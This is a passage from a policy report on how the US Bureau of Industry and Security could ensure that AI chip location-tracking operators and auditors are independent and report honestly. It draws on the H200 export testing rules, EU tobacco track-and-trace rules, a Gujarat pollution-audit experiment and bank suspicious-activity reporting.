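Accreditation should also be limited to regions where the operator has enough servers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of servers near countries with a high risk of diversion. A company with servers in Osaka and Seoul might be good at checking chips in Japan but of little use in Malaysia.

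The operator also needs an accurate list of the chips' public keys. If a corrupt employee replaced a diverted chip's public key with that of a decoy, the decoy could answer every challenge correctly. BIS could catch this by getting its own copy of the list directly from the chip designer and periodically comparing it with the operator's.

Before accreditation, an applicant could show how often its system wrongly clears a machine that is outside the permitted area. An applicant that made no mistakes in 300 independent tests would have shown, with about 95% confidence, that its error rate was below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would have only about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing them all. To be independent, the tests would have to use many different places and networks, since 300 pings to one machine mostly repeat the same test.

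BIS would also need the false alarm rate. With a million chips checked monthly, even a 0.1% rate would produce 1,000 false alarms a month. An applicant could reduce this number by making its system more lenient, so BIS should look at both rates from the same set of tests.

Any staff who received intelligence from BIS about suspected smugglers would need security clearances, though technicians who only maintain the servers probably would not. Requiring clearances for everyone would make it hard to hire local staff near foreign landmarks and would do little to stop a company from altering its own records.

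BIS should require the operator to keep the original timings, because a later investigator can't check a conclusion such as "in Malaysia" without them. Keeping them for five years would match BIS's usual rule for export records, though a longer history would be more useful to a thief. The duty to report incidents has to cover the operator's own calibration errors as well as break-ins.

Replacing a landmark operator could be technically difficult as well as disruptive. The chips must be able to recognise genuine landmarks, or an impostor could deceive them. If their firmware trusts only the old operator's keys, a new operator can't begin until the designer writes an update and customers install it, and smugglers would have no reason to install it promptly. BIS could avoid this problem by holding a master key that the firmware trusts. It would use this key to sign a certificate for each accredited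 operator, and could remove an operator by cancelling its certificate. BIS should keep the key on a machine with no network connection, because its networks did so badly in the simulated attacks.

The operator might also run out of money. Based on the IAPS estimate of a landmark network's cost, a reserve of $1.25 million to $6.25 million would keep the servers running for six months while BIS found a successor.

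### The laboratory tests for H200 exports

The nearest precedent for an independent chip auditor in American export control is the testing laboratory required by *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 15 January. Under the rule, BIS reviews exports of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. Among other conditions, a qualified third-party laboratory must review every shipment before it leaves the United States.

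The laboratory confirms that the exporter has described the chips' capabilities accurately, including their processing performance and memory bandwidth. This should prevent an exporter from sending more powerful chips under an H200 licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the condition as a test of "performance and security", but the rule's preamble describes a check of technical capabilities and functions, which would give little reassurance to a Chinese buyer worried about hidden backdoors.

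The laboratory may test a representative sample instead of every chip. It chooses the sample itself, so the exporter can't set aside a few compliant chips for testing. If 1% of the chips in a large batch were too powerful, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, but a sample of 30 would have only a 26% chance.

The preamble also sets out who may do the testing. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and test the chips there. No company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo may control it. The laboratory must also have the expertise to test the chips and no financial interest in any party to the transaction. According to *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, the exporter must give BIS the laboratory's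 written confirmation before each shipment.

BIS could reuse most of these conditions for landmark operators and auditors. However, the ban on financial interests stops a laboratory from owning part of Nvidia, but not from depending on Nvidia for most of its income. The preamble adds that third-party laboratories must be free from any ties to manufacturers or suppliers, which should exclude a laboratory that Nvidia owns. Yet according to Morgan Lewis, the exporter finds and hires the laboratory, so there will always be some commercial tie. The arrangement is closer to a list of qualifications than to the accreditation that IAPS proposes, in which BIS would approve both the firm and its plan.

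The testing condition also served to raise money, because sending the chips through an American laboratory made them subject to a 25% import tariff. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, explain that Nvidia could otherwise have sent finished chips straight from Taiwan to China. The government would collect the tariff whether or not the test was thorough.

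BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China so far, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (AsiaOne, 2026). China was also restricting imports. In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that ByteDance and Tencent were receiving their first deliveries, but that most of the chips each could buy under American licences had to stay outside the mainland.

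Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed data-centre chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers for the quarter ending 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That is hard to reconcile with the sales figure, because 600,000 chips for $2.4 billion would be only $4,000 each. If exporters followed the rule, BIS has a laboratory confirmation for every shipment and could work out how many chips left the United States under licence.

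BIS has shown that it can write independence conditions for private testers, but press coverage has focused on the volumes and the buyers rather than the laboratories' findings, so there is little public evidence about how well those conditions work. The laboratories also have an easier job than a tracking operator, because a chip's location can change from one day to the next, while its performance normally stays the same after the test and a second laboratory can repeat the measurement.

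BIS also can't learn anything about the buyer from a performance test. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* summarises a New York Times investigation into New Matrix, a company that the Commerce Department had approved to buy H200s. The newspaper found an empty building at the company's listed address, and corporate records linked the company's owners to a private equity firm under American restrictions. A routine visit by an auditor before the sale would probably have raised questions.

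The approval may also reflect pressure within BIS. Three people said Kessler had pushed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If BIS accredited auditors to speed up exports, it could face similar pressure to approve lenient auditors. Published criteria would make it harder to do so, particularly if BIS also had to publish its reasons for accrediting each firm.

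## Rules on ownership, payment and assignment

A firm can meet every technical standard and still give a company an overly favorable report if that company owns part of it, pays it or can replace it next year. Nobody has yet tried rules to prevent this in AI chip tracking. But the European Union has ownership rules for companies that track cigarettes, and economists have tested new ways of paying and assigning pollution auditors in India.

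### Why governments kept cigarette makers out

Thirty years ago, cigarette smuggling worked much as chip diversion does now. *Do almost 200 billion unique identifiers on tobacco products facilitate investigations* (Joossens and Roman, 2025) describes containers that left legally, with no duty paid, for countries where the cigarettes had no market, and then disappeared. About a third of the world's cigarette exports ended up on the illicit market in the 1990s, according to *Tobacco industry’s elaborate attempts to control a global track and trace system* (Gilmore, Gallagher and Rowell, 2018). The manufacturers made their profit when they sold to the distributor, whatever happened to the cigarettes afterwards. Some were more directly involved in the smuggling, including Canada's four major tobacco companies, which pleaded guilty to it between 2008 and 2010 and were fined a total of 1.7 billion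 Canadian dollars.

The WHO's *Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products*, which governments adopted in 2012, requires each member country to have a tracking system for cigarette packs. The tobacco industry already had its own system to offer by then, but under Article 8 the government's duties "shall not be performed by or delegated to the tobacco industry".

Philip Morris International applied for a patent on that system, later called Codentify, in October 2004. Three months earlier, it had agreed to pay the EU $1.25 billion over 12 years to end a smuggling lawsuit. Codentify prints a 12-character code, derived from a digital signature on the production details, on each pack. In 2010, while governments were still negotiating the protocol, Philip Morris licensed Codentify free of charge to its three main competitors, and the four companies promoted it to governments together.

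The tobacco companies knew that governments would be wary of Codentify, the industry's own tracking system. Their agreement said that "an independent reputable organization" would run it, but leaked documents suggest that they meant to choose the organisation themselves. In Kenya's 2012 tender for a tracking system, British American Tobacco worked through a Danish company, FractureCode. Emails indicate that British American Tobacco bought the tender documents for FractureCode and drafted a letter of protest for FractureCode to send to the tax authority. Kenya chose a rival supplier, SICPA. Between 2013 and 2015, legal sales of cigarettes and cigars rose by 49% and tobacco tax revenue rose by 20%. Without a comparable country that chose Codentify, it is hard to know how much of these increases came from SICPA's independence.

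In June 2016, three weeks before the EU ratified the protocol, the industry's association announced that it had sold Codentify to a new company, Inexto, reportedly for one Swiss franc. Philip Morris said Codentify now complied with the WHO's rules. But Inexto's managing director had worked for Philip Morris for 14 years, and he and two other senior staff were among Codentify's inventors. A Philip Morris company still owned Codentify's trademarks four months after the announcement, though Philip Morris said in 2018 that it had assigned them all to Inexto.

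Gilmore and colleagues conclude that governments should reject any system based on technology that a tobacco company has ever owned. They argue that a rule requiring officials to keep searching patent registers and company accounts would be too hard to apply. *Assessment of the European Union's illicit trade agreements* raises a different objection, that the protocol requires the government to control the tracking system. This objection would hold even if Inexto were fully independent.

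The history is a strong argument for keeping cigarette makers away from the records. It is a weaker argument against Nvidia, which shares their interest in repeat orders, because nobody has shown that Nvidia took part in smuggling. Codentify's sale to Inexto is probably the most useful part of the history for BIS. If Nvidia transferred Fleet Intelligence to a new company with the same managers, Nvidia would no longer own the operator, but the operator might be no more willing to report Nvidia's customers.

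### The EU's independence tests

Article 35 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/574* (2018) sets out the tests, which apply to companies that issue the codes, store the data or supply anti-tampering devices for the production line, and to their subcontractors.

| Test | What the company must show |
|---|---|
| Legal | The tobacco industry does not control it directly or indirectly, including through a minority shareholding |
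| Financial, before appointment | Less than 10% of its annual worldwide turnover came from the tobacco sector over the past two calendar years |
| Financial, after appointment | No more than 20% of its turnover comes from the tobacco sector in any calendar year |
| Personal | Its managers and directors have had no role in a tobacco company for five years, and neither they nor their close family have a financial interest in one |

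Public bodies pass automatically. Two health groups, SFP and ECL (2018), had asked for stricter limits of 5% before the contract and 15% afterwards.

Inexto's managing director had authority to sign for a Philip Morris company until November 2016, so he would probably have failed the personal test until November 2021, two and a half years after the EU system started.

The financial test might work as follows for a hypothetical chip-tracking firm with a turnover of $40 million a year, including $3 million from a chip designer for unrelated services. At 7.5% of turnover, the designer's payments pass the EU's first test but would fail the health groups' version. The firm then wins a contract worth $8 million a year to track the designer's chips. If the designer pays for the contract, it provides $11 million of the firm's $48 million turnover, or 23%, which breaks the 20% limit. If BIS pays,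 the designer's share falls to about 6%.

The limits cover income from the whole chip industry, not just one customer. If the firm had also earned $2 million from a second designer before its appointment, its share would have been 12.5%, which is over the limit at the start. BIS would therefore have to define the chip industry, which should probably include server makers and large cloud companies as well as designers.

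A percentage limit is also much easier for a large company to meet. The test can cover a whole corporate group, so a group with $20 billion in turnover could earn $1.9 billion a year from chip companies and still be under 10%. Its managers would be reluctant to upset those clients. A firm that only tracks chips would get almost all its income from the industry if the industry paid for tracking, so it could never stay under 20%. BIS could fix this by not counting tracking fees when the payer has no say in who receives them, and by adding a dollar limit for large groups.

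Under these tests, Nvidia could not operate the landmarks or the registry, but it could still put the keys in its chips. Even SFP and ECL, which wanted the tobacco industry to have as small a role as possible, accepted that cigarette makers would print the codes on their own packs. The comparison is imperfect because Nvidia would also keep control of the firmware.

### How well the tobacco rules have worked

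Article 35 relies heavily on companies to report honestly on themselves. For example, suppliers use the Cyprus Ministry of Finance's *Declaration of legal and financial independence for providers of anti-tampering devices* to declare that they meet the tests, though the authorities may verify this. A company must also report changes that could affect its independence, but only if they last for two consecutive calendar years. Read literally, this rule might leave a company that went over the 20% limit in January 2028 with nothing to report until the end of 2029. In a companion regulation, the European Commission (2018) provided for revoking its approval of a data storage company that turns out not to be independent.

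The manufacturers also kept some influence over who does the work. Each one chooses and pays the company that stores its data, and proposes and pays the auditor that checks that company, although the Commission has to approve both. A second company, under contract to the Commission, keeps a copy of all the data. The copy would reveal if the first company later altered a record, but not if the manufacturer supplied false information to begin with.

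Tobacco Asia's *Commission hits back on track and trace* reports that a Commission official said the independence criteria would strictly exclude companies with ties to the industry. In 2021 the Commission reported considerable problems with the quality of the system's data, including tax numbers, details of production machines and the last movements of packs to shops. In 2023 Luk Joossens, an adviser to a health group, found that industry interference was still high in countries that had joined the protocol, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *Monitoring and tracing of tobacco products* (2023).

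The system's effect on smuggling is also disputed. In its own evaluation, the Commission credits the system with helping to maintain a long-term fall in illicit trade. Ward, in *ITSA Calls for Reform as EU Reviews Tobacco Traceability System*, cites evidence that the illicit market is growing. But he was writing for a trade association of companies that make tax stamps, a rival technology, and one of the studies he cites had tobacco industry funding. None of these findings shows how many companies stayed within the turnover limits, which BIS would most want to know before copying those limits.

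Article 35 also does not cover ties between the operator and the government. Members of the European Parliament questioned why Dentsu Tracking, which has a central role in the EU system, had hired a former official of the Commission's health department, according to Tobacco Reporter's *EU Tracking System Under Fire in Panama*. Dentsu denied that the former official had helped award its contract or was using his Commission contacts on its behalf. BIS could avoid such doubts by making officials who choose an operator wait a few years before working for it.

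The industry can influence the rules before any operator exists. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco industry influence over EU Track and Trace (T&T) consultation process* reports that two-thirds of the identified respondents to an EU consultation had financial links to tobacco companies, and that as a group they took positions similar to those of the large manufacturers. If BIS asks for comments on chip-tracking rules, it could require respondents to disclose who funds them.

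### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The ownership tests do not help when an auditor has no ties to a client but wants that client to hire it again. The Indian state of Gujarat had this problem. From 1996, plants likely to cause serious pollution had to submit an independent audit every year. The regulator certified the auditors and renewed their certificates every two years. No audit team could take more than 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

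But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors presumably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

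- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, or about $900, which covered the cost of an average audit and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew the odds but not which plants the colleges would visit.
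- In the second year, auditors earned more for accuracy. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. About 29% of the auditors' readings there had falsely shown that a plant was within the legal limit. The worst results were for airborne particles, where auditors found 7% of plants over the limit and the colleges found 59%. Most of the auditors' figures were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

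Under the new system, audit firms falsely reported compliance about 80% less often, in roughly 5% of readings. Some firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came largely from the rules rather than from better firms joining the scheme.

Pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants and was mostly in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. The regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for plants far above the limits, so other plants had less to fear from an honest report. Similarly, an honest chip auditor would deter smugglers only if BIS acted on the auditor's reports.

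### Which part made the difference

The experiment cannot show which change mattered most, because every plant under the new system got all the changes. To separate the effects, Duflo and colleagues would have needed other groups of plants with only some of the changes, and they had too few plants for that.

The parts also depend on one another. A plant that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, even if the fee is fixed. Random assignment prevents this, but an auditor whose fee doesn't cover the measurements may still invent them. Without checks, a better-paid auditor can still file the same false report. If checks are the only change, auditors who want more work from the plants still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

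Some separate evidence supports the bonus. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump at the other plants. But the researchers introduced the bonus everywhere at the same time, so this result depends on assumptions about how the reports would have changed without it.

An accuracy bonus would be harder to design for chip audits than for pollution audits. More than 40% of the pollution readings were actually over the limit, so an auditor who always reported compliance was often wrong. If only 1% of data centres were missing chips, an auditor could report every site as complete without visiting any of them and be right 99% of the time. BIS would have to reward details that an auditor can only get on site, such as signed replies from chips in randomly chosen racks.

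The researchers also raised the money for the central fund themselves. The results show what can happen when the plant doesn't choose or pay its auditor, but not whether plants would accept a charge to support such a fund. The experiment lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors. The researchers tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300.

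### Who could pay for chip tracking

| Arrangement | Who bears the cost | Conflict that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The chip holder hires the operator or auditor | The holder, with the highest cost per chip at small sites | The company under suspicion chooses who checks it |
| The exporter hires them | The exporter at first, then probably its customers through higher prices | The exporter wants to keep its customers and avoid evidence of a bad sale |
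| A levy on each chip pays into a fund, and BIS assigns the work | Exporters and buyers, in proportion to the number of chips | The firm has no client to please, but still wants more work from BIS |
| The government pays under a contract | Taxpayers | The firm wants BIS to renew the contract, and BIS may not want bad news |

The export auditor proposal from IAPS uses the first arrangement, with the importer hiring an accredited firm. This is close to Gujarat's old system, which also used certified auditors. The arrangement also costs small companies more per chip. At IAPS's implied price of about $3,000 per visit, one visit a year costs 30 cents per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $60 per chip at a site with 50.

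The second arrangement resembles the laboratory tests for H200 exports. An exporter is a better client than a suspected smuggler because it can lose its export privileges, but it still has reasons to prefer a lenient operator. BIS could reduce the problem by requiring exporters to get its approval before dismissing an operator.

A levy would be affordable. IAPS's estimate for inspections, plus the upper end of its estimate for landmarks, is about $15 million a year for a million chips, or $15 per chip. Over five years that is $75, about 0.2% of the price of a $35,000 chip. If inspections cost ten times as much as IAPS expects, the five-year total would be about $190 per chip, or 0.5% of the price.

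The EU already charges the tobacco industry in this way. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/448* (2023), manufacturers and importers pay the ordinary costs of storing the data, in proportion to the number of codes they request. Their payments also cover the central database, whose operator is chosen by the Commission and can't be dismissed by the industry.

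The United States would have to design its levy carefully, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that exporters did not have to pay a harbour charge, because the amount depended on the value of their cargo and not on their use of the harbour. A chip levy would therefore be safer if it were based on the cost of tracking rather than the price of the chip. BIS would probably also need authority from Congress to collect it. If the levy is due at export, BIS should keep part of the money in reserve for later checks, in case sales fall.

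A government contract avoids these legal problems and gives the chip industry no influence over the firm's income. But Congress could cut the budget, and an administration that wants to promote exports might prefer a contractor that finds little. A levy doesn't fully remove the risk of such a preference, because BIS would still choose the contractor. Random assignment would make it harder for BIS to favour a lenient firm.

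For inspections, the best arrangement is probably to fund the work through a levy and assign it at random among accredited firms that have no ties to the site. BIS could give each firm work in proportion to its number of qualified staff, as the researchers did in Gujarat. It should pay more for large or remote sites, since a flat fee would tempt firms to be less thorough on expensive visits. A chip holder could be allowed to object to an auditor that works for a competitor, but unlimited objections would once again let it seek out a lenient auditor.

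Having BIS set the fees would eliminate the price competition that IAPS hopes for. But at a few dollars per chip, paying somewhat too much is a smaller risk than paying so little that firms skip the work.

Landmark operators can't change with every visit, because an operator needs time to calibrate its servers for a region. Duflo and colleagues similarly suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. BIS could offer each region to qualified firms for a few years at a time and pay the winner from the levy. It could also send randomly assigned inspectors to sites where that operator's readings look suspicious, and to some where they don't.

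## Who decides what is reported to the government

Someone has to decide which readings are worth reporting, so BIS could hear about very few diversions even from an independent, properly paid operator. The law can limit that discretion by specifying what triggers a report, how long the operator may wait before filing it and what it must do with the alerts it dismisses.

### From a slow reply to a report

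Suppose a server registered in Johor, in southern Malaysia, normally answers a landmark in Singapore within 2 ms. One Monday its fastest reply takes 25 ms. The server could now be anywhere within 2,500 km of Singapore, which includes the Chinese island of Hainan. But it may not have moved, because a broken cable or a firewall change could also slow its replies.

The operator makes several decisions before BIS hears anything. It decides whether a 25 ms reply is slow enough to count as an alert, and how many more readings to take. If the slow replies continue, it will probably ask the data centre why, and the data centre may blame its network provider. The operator can accept this explanation or ask for proof, such as a live video of the server. It then decides whether to write to BIS, and how much of the history to include.

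An operator that wants to protect a client can avoid or delay reporting it without falsifying anything, for example by taking another week of readings or accepting a plausible excuse. A rule that punished only false reports would not prevent this.

### The two triggers in the Chip Security Act

The bill's sponsors have tried two triggers for reporting. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a replacement text proposed that July, would have required companies with an export licence to report "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been tampered with. The version that Huizenga offered in June 2026 instead refers to a failure to confirm that nobody has diverted the chip.

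| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes | Only if the Secretary includes it in the final rule |
| Who reports? | The holder of the export licence or other authorisation | The text names nobody |
| What triggers a report? | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | Failure to confirm that nobody has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", including cases with evidence of tampering |
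| How soon? | "Promptly" | After a reasonable time to check or repair the security mechanism |

The 2025 draft doesn't define "credible", so the company would have decided for itself whether information was credible. The duty to report fell on the licence holder, which is usually the exporter, not on the operator. If the operator didn't share its suspicions, the exporter might have no credible information to report. An exporter could write a contract under which the operator passed on only confirmed cases.

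Under the June text, a chip that does not reply could be reportable even without evidence against its owner. The Johor server would be reportable if its slow replies continued. This leaves less to the operator's judgement but leads to more reports about honest owners.

The June text is narrower in other ways. A destination of concern is a country under an American arms embargo, or another country that the Secretary adds. If a reading shows that a chip has moved from Malaysia to Thailand, it also confirms that the chip isn't in China, so there may be nothing to report. The same applies if the chip stays in Malaysia but passes to another company. The 2025 draft covered both cases, and either could be the first step in a diversion. BIS could still require reports in both cases through licence conditions.

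The final text, still unreleased on 4 December, could change this. Replacing "may include" with "shall include" would be enough to make reporting compulsory.

BIS would also have to decide how much repair time is reasonable. A ship can sail from Malaysia to southern China in roughly a week, so if owners had 30 days to make repairs, smuggled chips could be running in China before BIS learned that they were silent. The limit could depend on how unusual the failure is. At the replacement rate of 0.45% a year that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a site with 1,000 chips would lose four or five a year to breakdowns. A month is reasonable for one silent chip. But if 40 go silent in the same week, the likely innocent explanation is a power or network failure, which the data centre should be able to prove within a day or two.

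### Why most alerts would be false

Even an accurate system produces mostly false alarms when diversion is rare. In a hypothetical example, an operator tracks 100,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 100. If the system flags 90% of the diverted chips and 0.5% of the others, it raises 90 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

diverted chips flagged = 100 × 0.90 = 90

other chips flagged = 99,900 × 0.005 ≈ 500

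share of alerts that are real = 90 ÷ 590 ≈ 15%

About 17 of every 20 alerts would therefore concern a chip that nobody had moved. The system would also miss ten diverted chips.

A second reading can help a great deal, depending on what caused the first false alarm.

| When the system raises an alert | Diverted chips flagged | Other chips flagged | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one suspicious reading | 90 | 500 | 15% |
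| After two, if errors are independent | 81 | 2 or 3 | 97% |
| After two, if 400 of the 500 false alarms have a lasting cause | 81 | 400 | 17% |

The middle row assumes that a chip's second reading is independent of its first. That is reasonable if the delay comes from a burst of congestion, which will probably have cleared by the next day. But some internet routes are always indirect, and a chip at the end of one will look too far away in every reading. If most false alarms come from such routes, taking 20 readings instead of two will barely help.

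Repeating the check also won't catch a smuggler who has copied a chip's key to a decoy, because the decoy will pass each check as easily as the first.

For lasting errors, a landmark on a different network is more useful than another reading from the same landmark, because the messages may take a better route. The operator can also group alerts by site. If 400 flagged chips sit in one data centre behind the same poor connection, one inquiry can explain them all. BIS should therefore count suspicious sites as well as chips, because one faulty cable could otherwise be mistaken for many separate violations.

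The operator might then be tempted to ignore alerts from that site, which would make it an attractive place to divert chips from. It would be safer to record the site's usual delay and raise an alert when the delay changes. If the site's chips normally reply in 25 ms, a reply in 40 ms still needs an explanation.

### Three rules for passing on alerts

BIS could ask for every alert, only those the operator finds credible, or the credible ones plus a random sample of those it dismissed. To compare these options, suppose an honest operator investigates the 590 alerts from single readings and dismisses 90% of the false alarms, but also 20% of the real cases.

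| Rule | Files BIS receives | Diverted chips among them | Flagged diversions BIS doesn't hear about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 590 | 90 | 0 |
| Credible alerts only | 122 | 72 | 18 |
| Credible alerts and a random 10% of the rest | About 169 | About 74 | About 16 |

Sending every alert to BIS gives the operator the least discretion, though the operator still sets the alert threshold unless BIS does. But the number of alerts would be a problem. With monthly checks and similar results each time, BIS would receive about 7,000 alerts a year for every 100,000 chips, many of them repeats. That is nearly five times the number of end-use checks it carries out now.

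The second rule gives BIS a much better set of files, 59% of which are real diversions. But BIS can't tell an operator that dismissed 18 diversions by mistake from one that dismissed 60 to please its clients. The second operator's reports might even look better, because it could send only the most obvious cases.

The sample makes that harder to hide. It adds 47 files to the 122 and has about an 85% chance of including at least one of the 18 mistakes. If the operator had hidden 60 diversions, BIS could expect to find about six more in the sample. The operator would have to submit its full list of alerts and decisions before BIS drew the sample, so that it couldn't alter the files afterwards. BIS would also need to investigate the sampled chips independently, since rereading the operator's reasons would show only whether they sounded convincing.

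The third rule is probably the best for routine alerts. BIS could require operators to send some types of alert immediately, such as when there is evidence of tampering or a whole rack suddenly stops responding. But the sample can't reveal diversions that never raised an alert.

### What happened with banks

American banks have worked under something like the second rule since 1996. A bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime. The report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The bank normally has 30 days to file after detecting the suspicious facts, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

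FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports from banks and other financial companies in fiscal year 2023. Banks dismiss many more alerts without filing a report. In a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, a trade group, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed about 640,000 reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of the reports.

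That last figure understates how useful the reports are. The banks' trade group had an interest in lighter rules, and investigators often search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. When the Government Accountability Office surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies, 72% said they had used reports filed under the same law in investigations between 2015 and 2018. A report that nobody reads on its own may still help later, when the same name appears in another case. Chip alerts could be useful in the same way if BIS could search them by owner, address and serial number.

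Banks file many reports defensively, because a regulator may fine a bank for failing to report a criminal but rarely punishes it for reporting an innocent customer. In the economist Előd Takáts's model, described in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), if the fine for a missed case is too high, banks report so many doubtful transactions that the reports no longer help investigators choose which to pursue. He suggests remedies including lower fines and a fee for each report.

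A chip operator hired by an exporter might under-report for fear of losing the client. If the operator were instead funded by a levy and assigned its work by BIS, its position would be closer to a bank's, and over-reporting would become the more likely problem. Charging the operator a fee for each report would then be risky, because it would discourage good reports as well as bad ones. BIS could instead publish each operator's rate of false reports together with the number of real cases that the samples showed it had missed.

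Banks also have a legal safe harbour, which protects them from customers' lawsuits over their reports. The June text has no equivalent, so a data centre might sue an operator for breaking a confidentiality agreement or damaging the data centre's reputation. Operators could get their clients' consent in advance, but a foreign data centre that isn't a client would not have given it. Congress could solve this with a short clause protecting reports made in good faith. The June text does apply the Export Control Reform Act's confidentiality provisions, which should generally keep the reports from the public and competitors.

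A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has reported them. An equally strict ban is impractical for chips, because the operator often has to ask the owner why a chip is not responding, and the owner has to know about a fault to fix it within the repair period. BIS could allow technical questions but forbid the operator to reveal that it has reported the site or that an inspection is coming. Even a technical question could warn a smuggler, so operators should be able to send serious cases to BIS without asking the owner first.

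TD Bank pleaded guilty in 2024 and agreed to pay American authorities about $3 billion after leaving most of its transactions outside its automatic monitoring. Checking the alerts the bank had dismissed would have revealed little, because the unmonitored transactions hadn't produced any. In chip tracking, comparing the monitored chips with sales records would reveal chips that had been left out.

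### Reporting by cloud companies

Location alerts don't cover rented computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security relies instead on its rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (November 2026). The rule requires data centres to have a licence to provide a significant amount of computing power to Chinese and other restricted companies, and to investigate who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

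The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of computing power. That is the maximum output of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited by The Vanguard USA. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies to one data centre or to several that operate as a linked whole. A Chinese company might therefore rent 700 H100s from each of three unconnected data centres without any of them crossing the threshold.

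| Duty | Who has it | What BIS learns without asking |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence for access above the threshold | The supplier before a shipment, or the data centre's owner or operator if the use changes later | The details in the application |
| Check customers' ownership and control | Data centres and chip exporters | Nothing |
| Keep records of the data centre's customer checks | The supplier | Nothing |
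| Warn recipients that a later change of use may need a licence | The supplier | Nothing |
| Report under the exemption for American companies in the five higher-risk countries | Law firms disagree | The contents of a monthly report |
| Report use of the exemption for commercial recommender systems | The company relying on it | That the company claims the exemption |

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes the duty to keep records. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) explains that companies must tell BIS when they use the exemption for recommender systems, which choose which products or posts to show people.

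Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) assigns the monthly reports to the American companies receiving the chips, while Morrison Foerster assigns them to the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips. Under Morrison Foerster's reading, the supplier must report on its own customer. Until BIS settles the question, a supplier and its customer would be wise to agree in writing who will report.

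Most of these duties produce records in a company's files rather than reports to BIS. Data centres that already served restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". After that, a cloud company that discovers such a tenant can apply for a licence or stop serving it. If the cloud company ends the contract, BIS may never learn of the tenant, which can then try another cloud company.

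The company must also consider whom its tenant serves because, according to Katten, the rule covers customers that train or provide AI models for restricted companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that cloud companies may need to know about their customers' customers, and that existing contracts may not entitle them to that information.

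One of the rule's better features is how it treats missing information. If a data centre can't or won't describe its customer checks, the supplier must resolve this warning sign before shipping. Katten goes further and advises suppliers that they are then presumed to know of a prohibited use. Under either reading, a data centre gains nothing by refusing to answer. The June text treats unconfirmed chips as reportable for the same reason.

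BIS may have to defend its authority to impose some of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had also supported the proposed Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. The journalist Andrew Moran reported that Nvidia said it would support legislation authorising the rule. The AI Overwatch Act, which Eastland expected in the same defence package as the Chip Security Act, has its own remote access provisions and might settle part of the question.

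### Penalties and records

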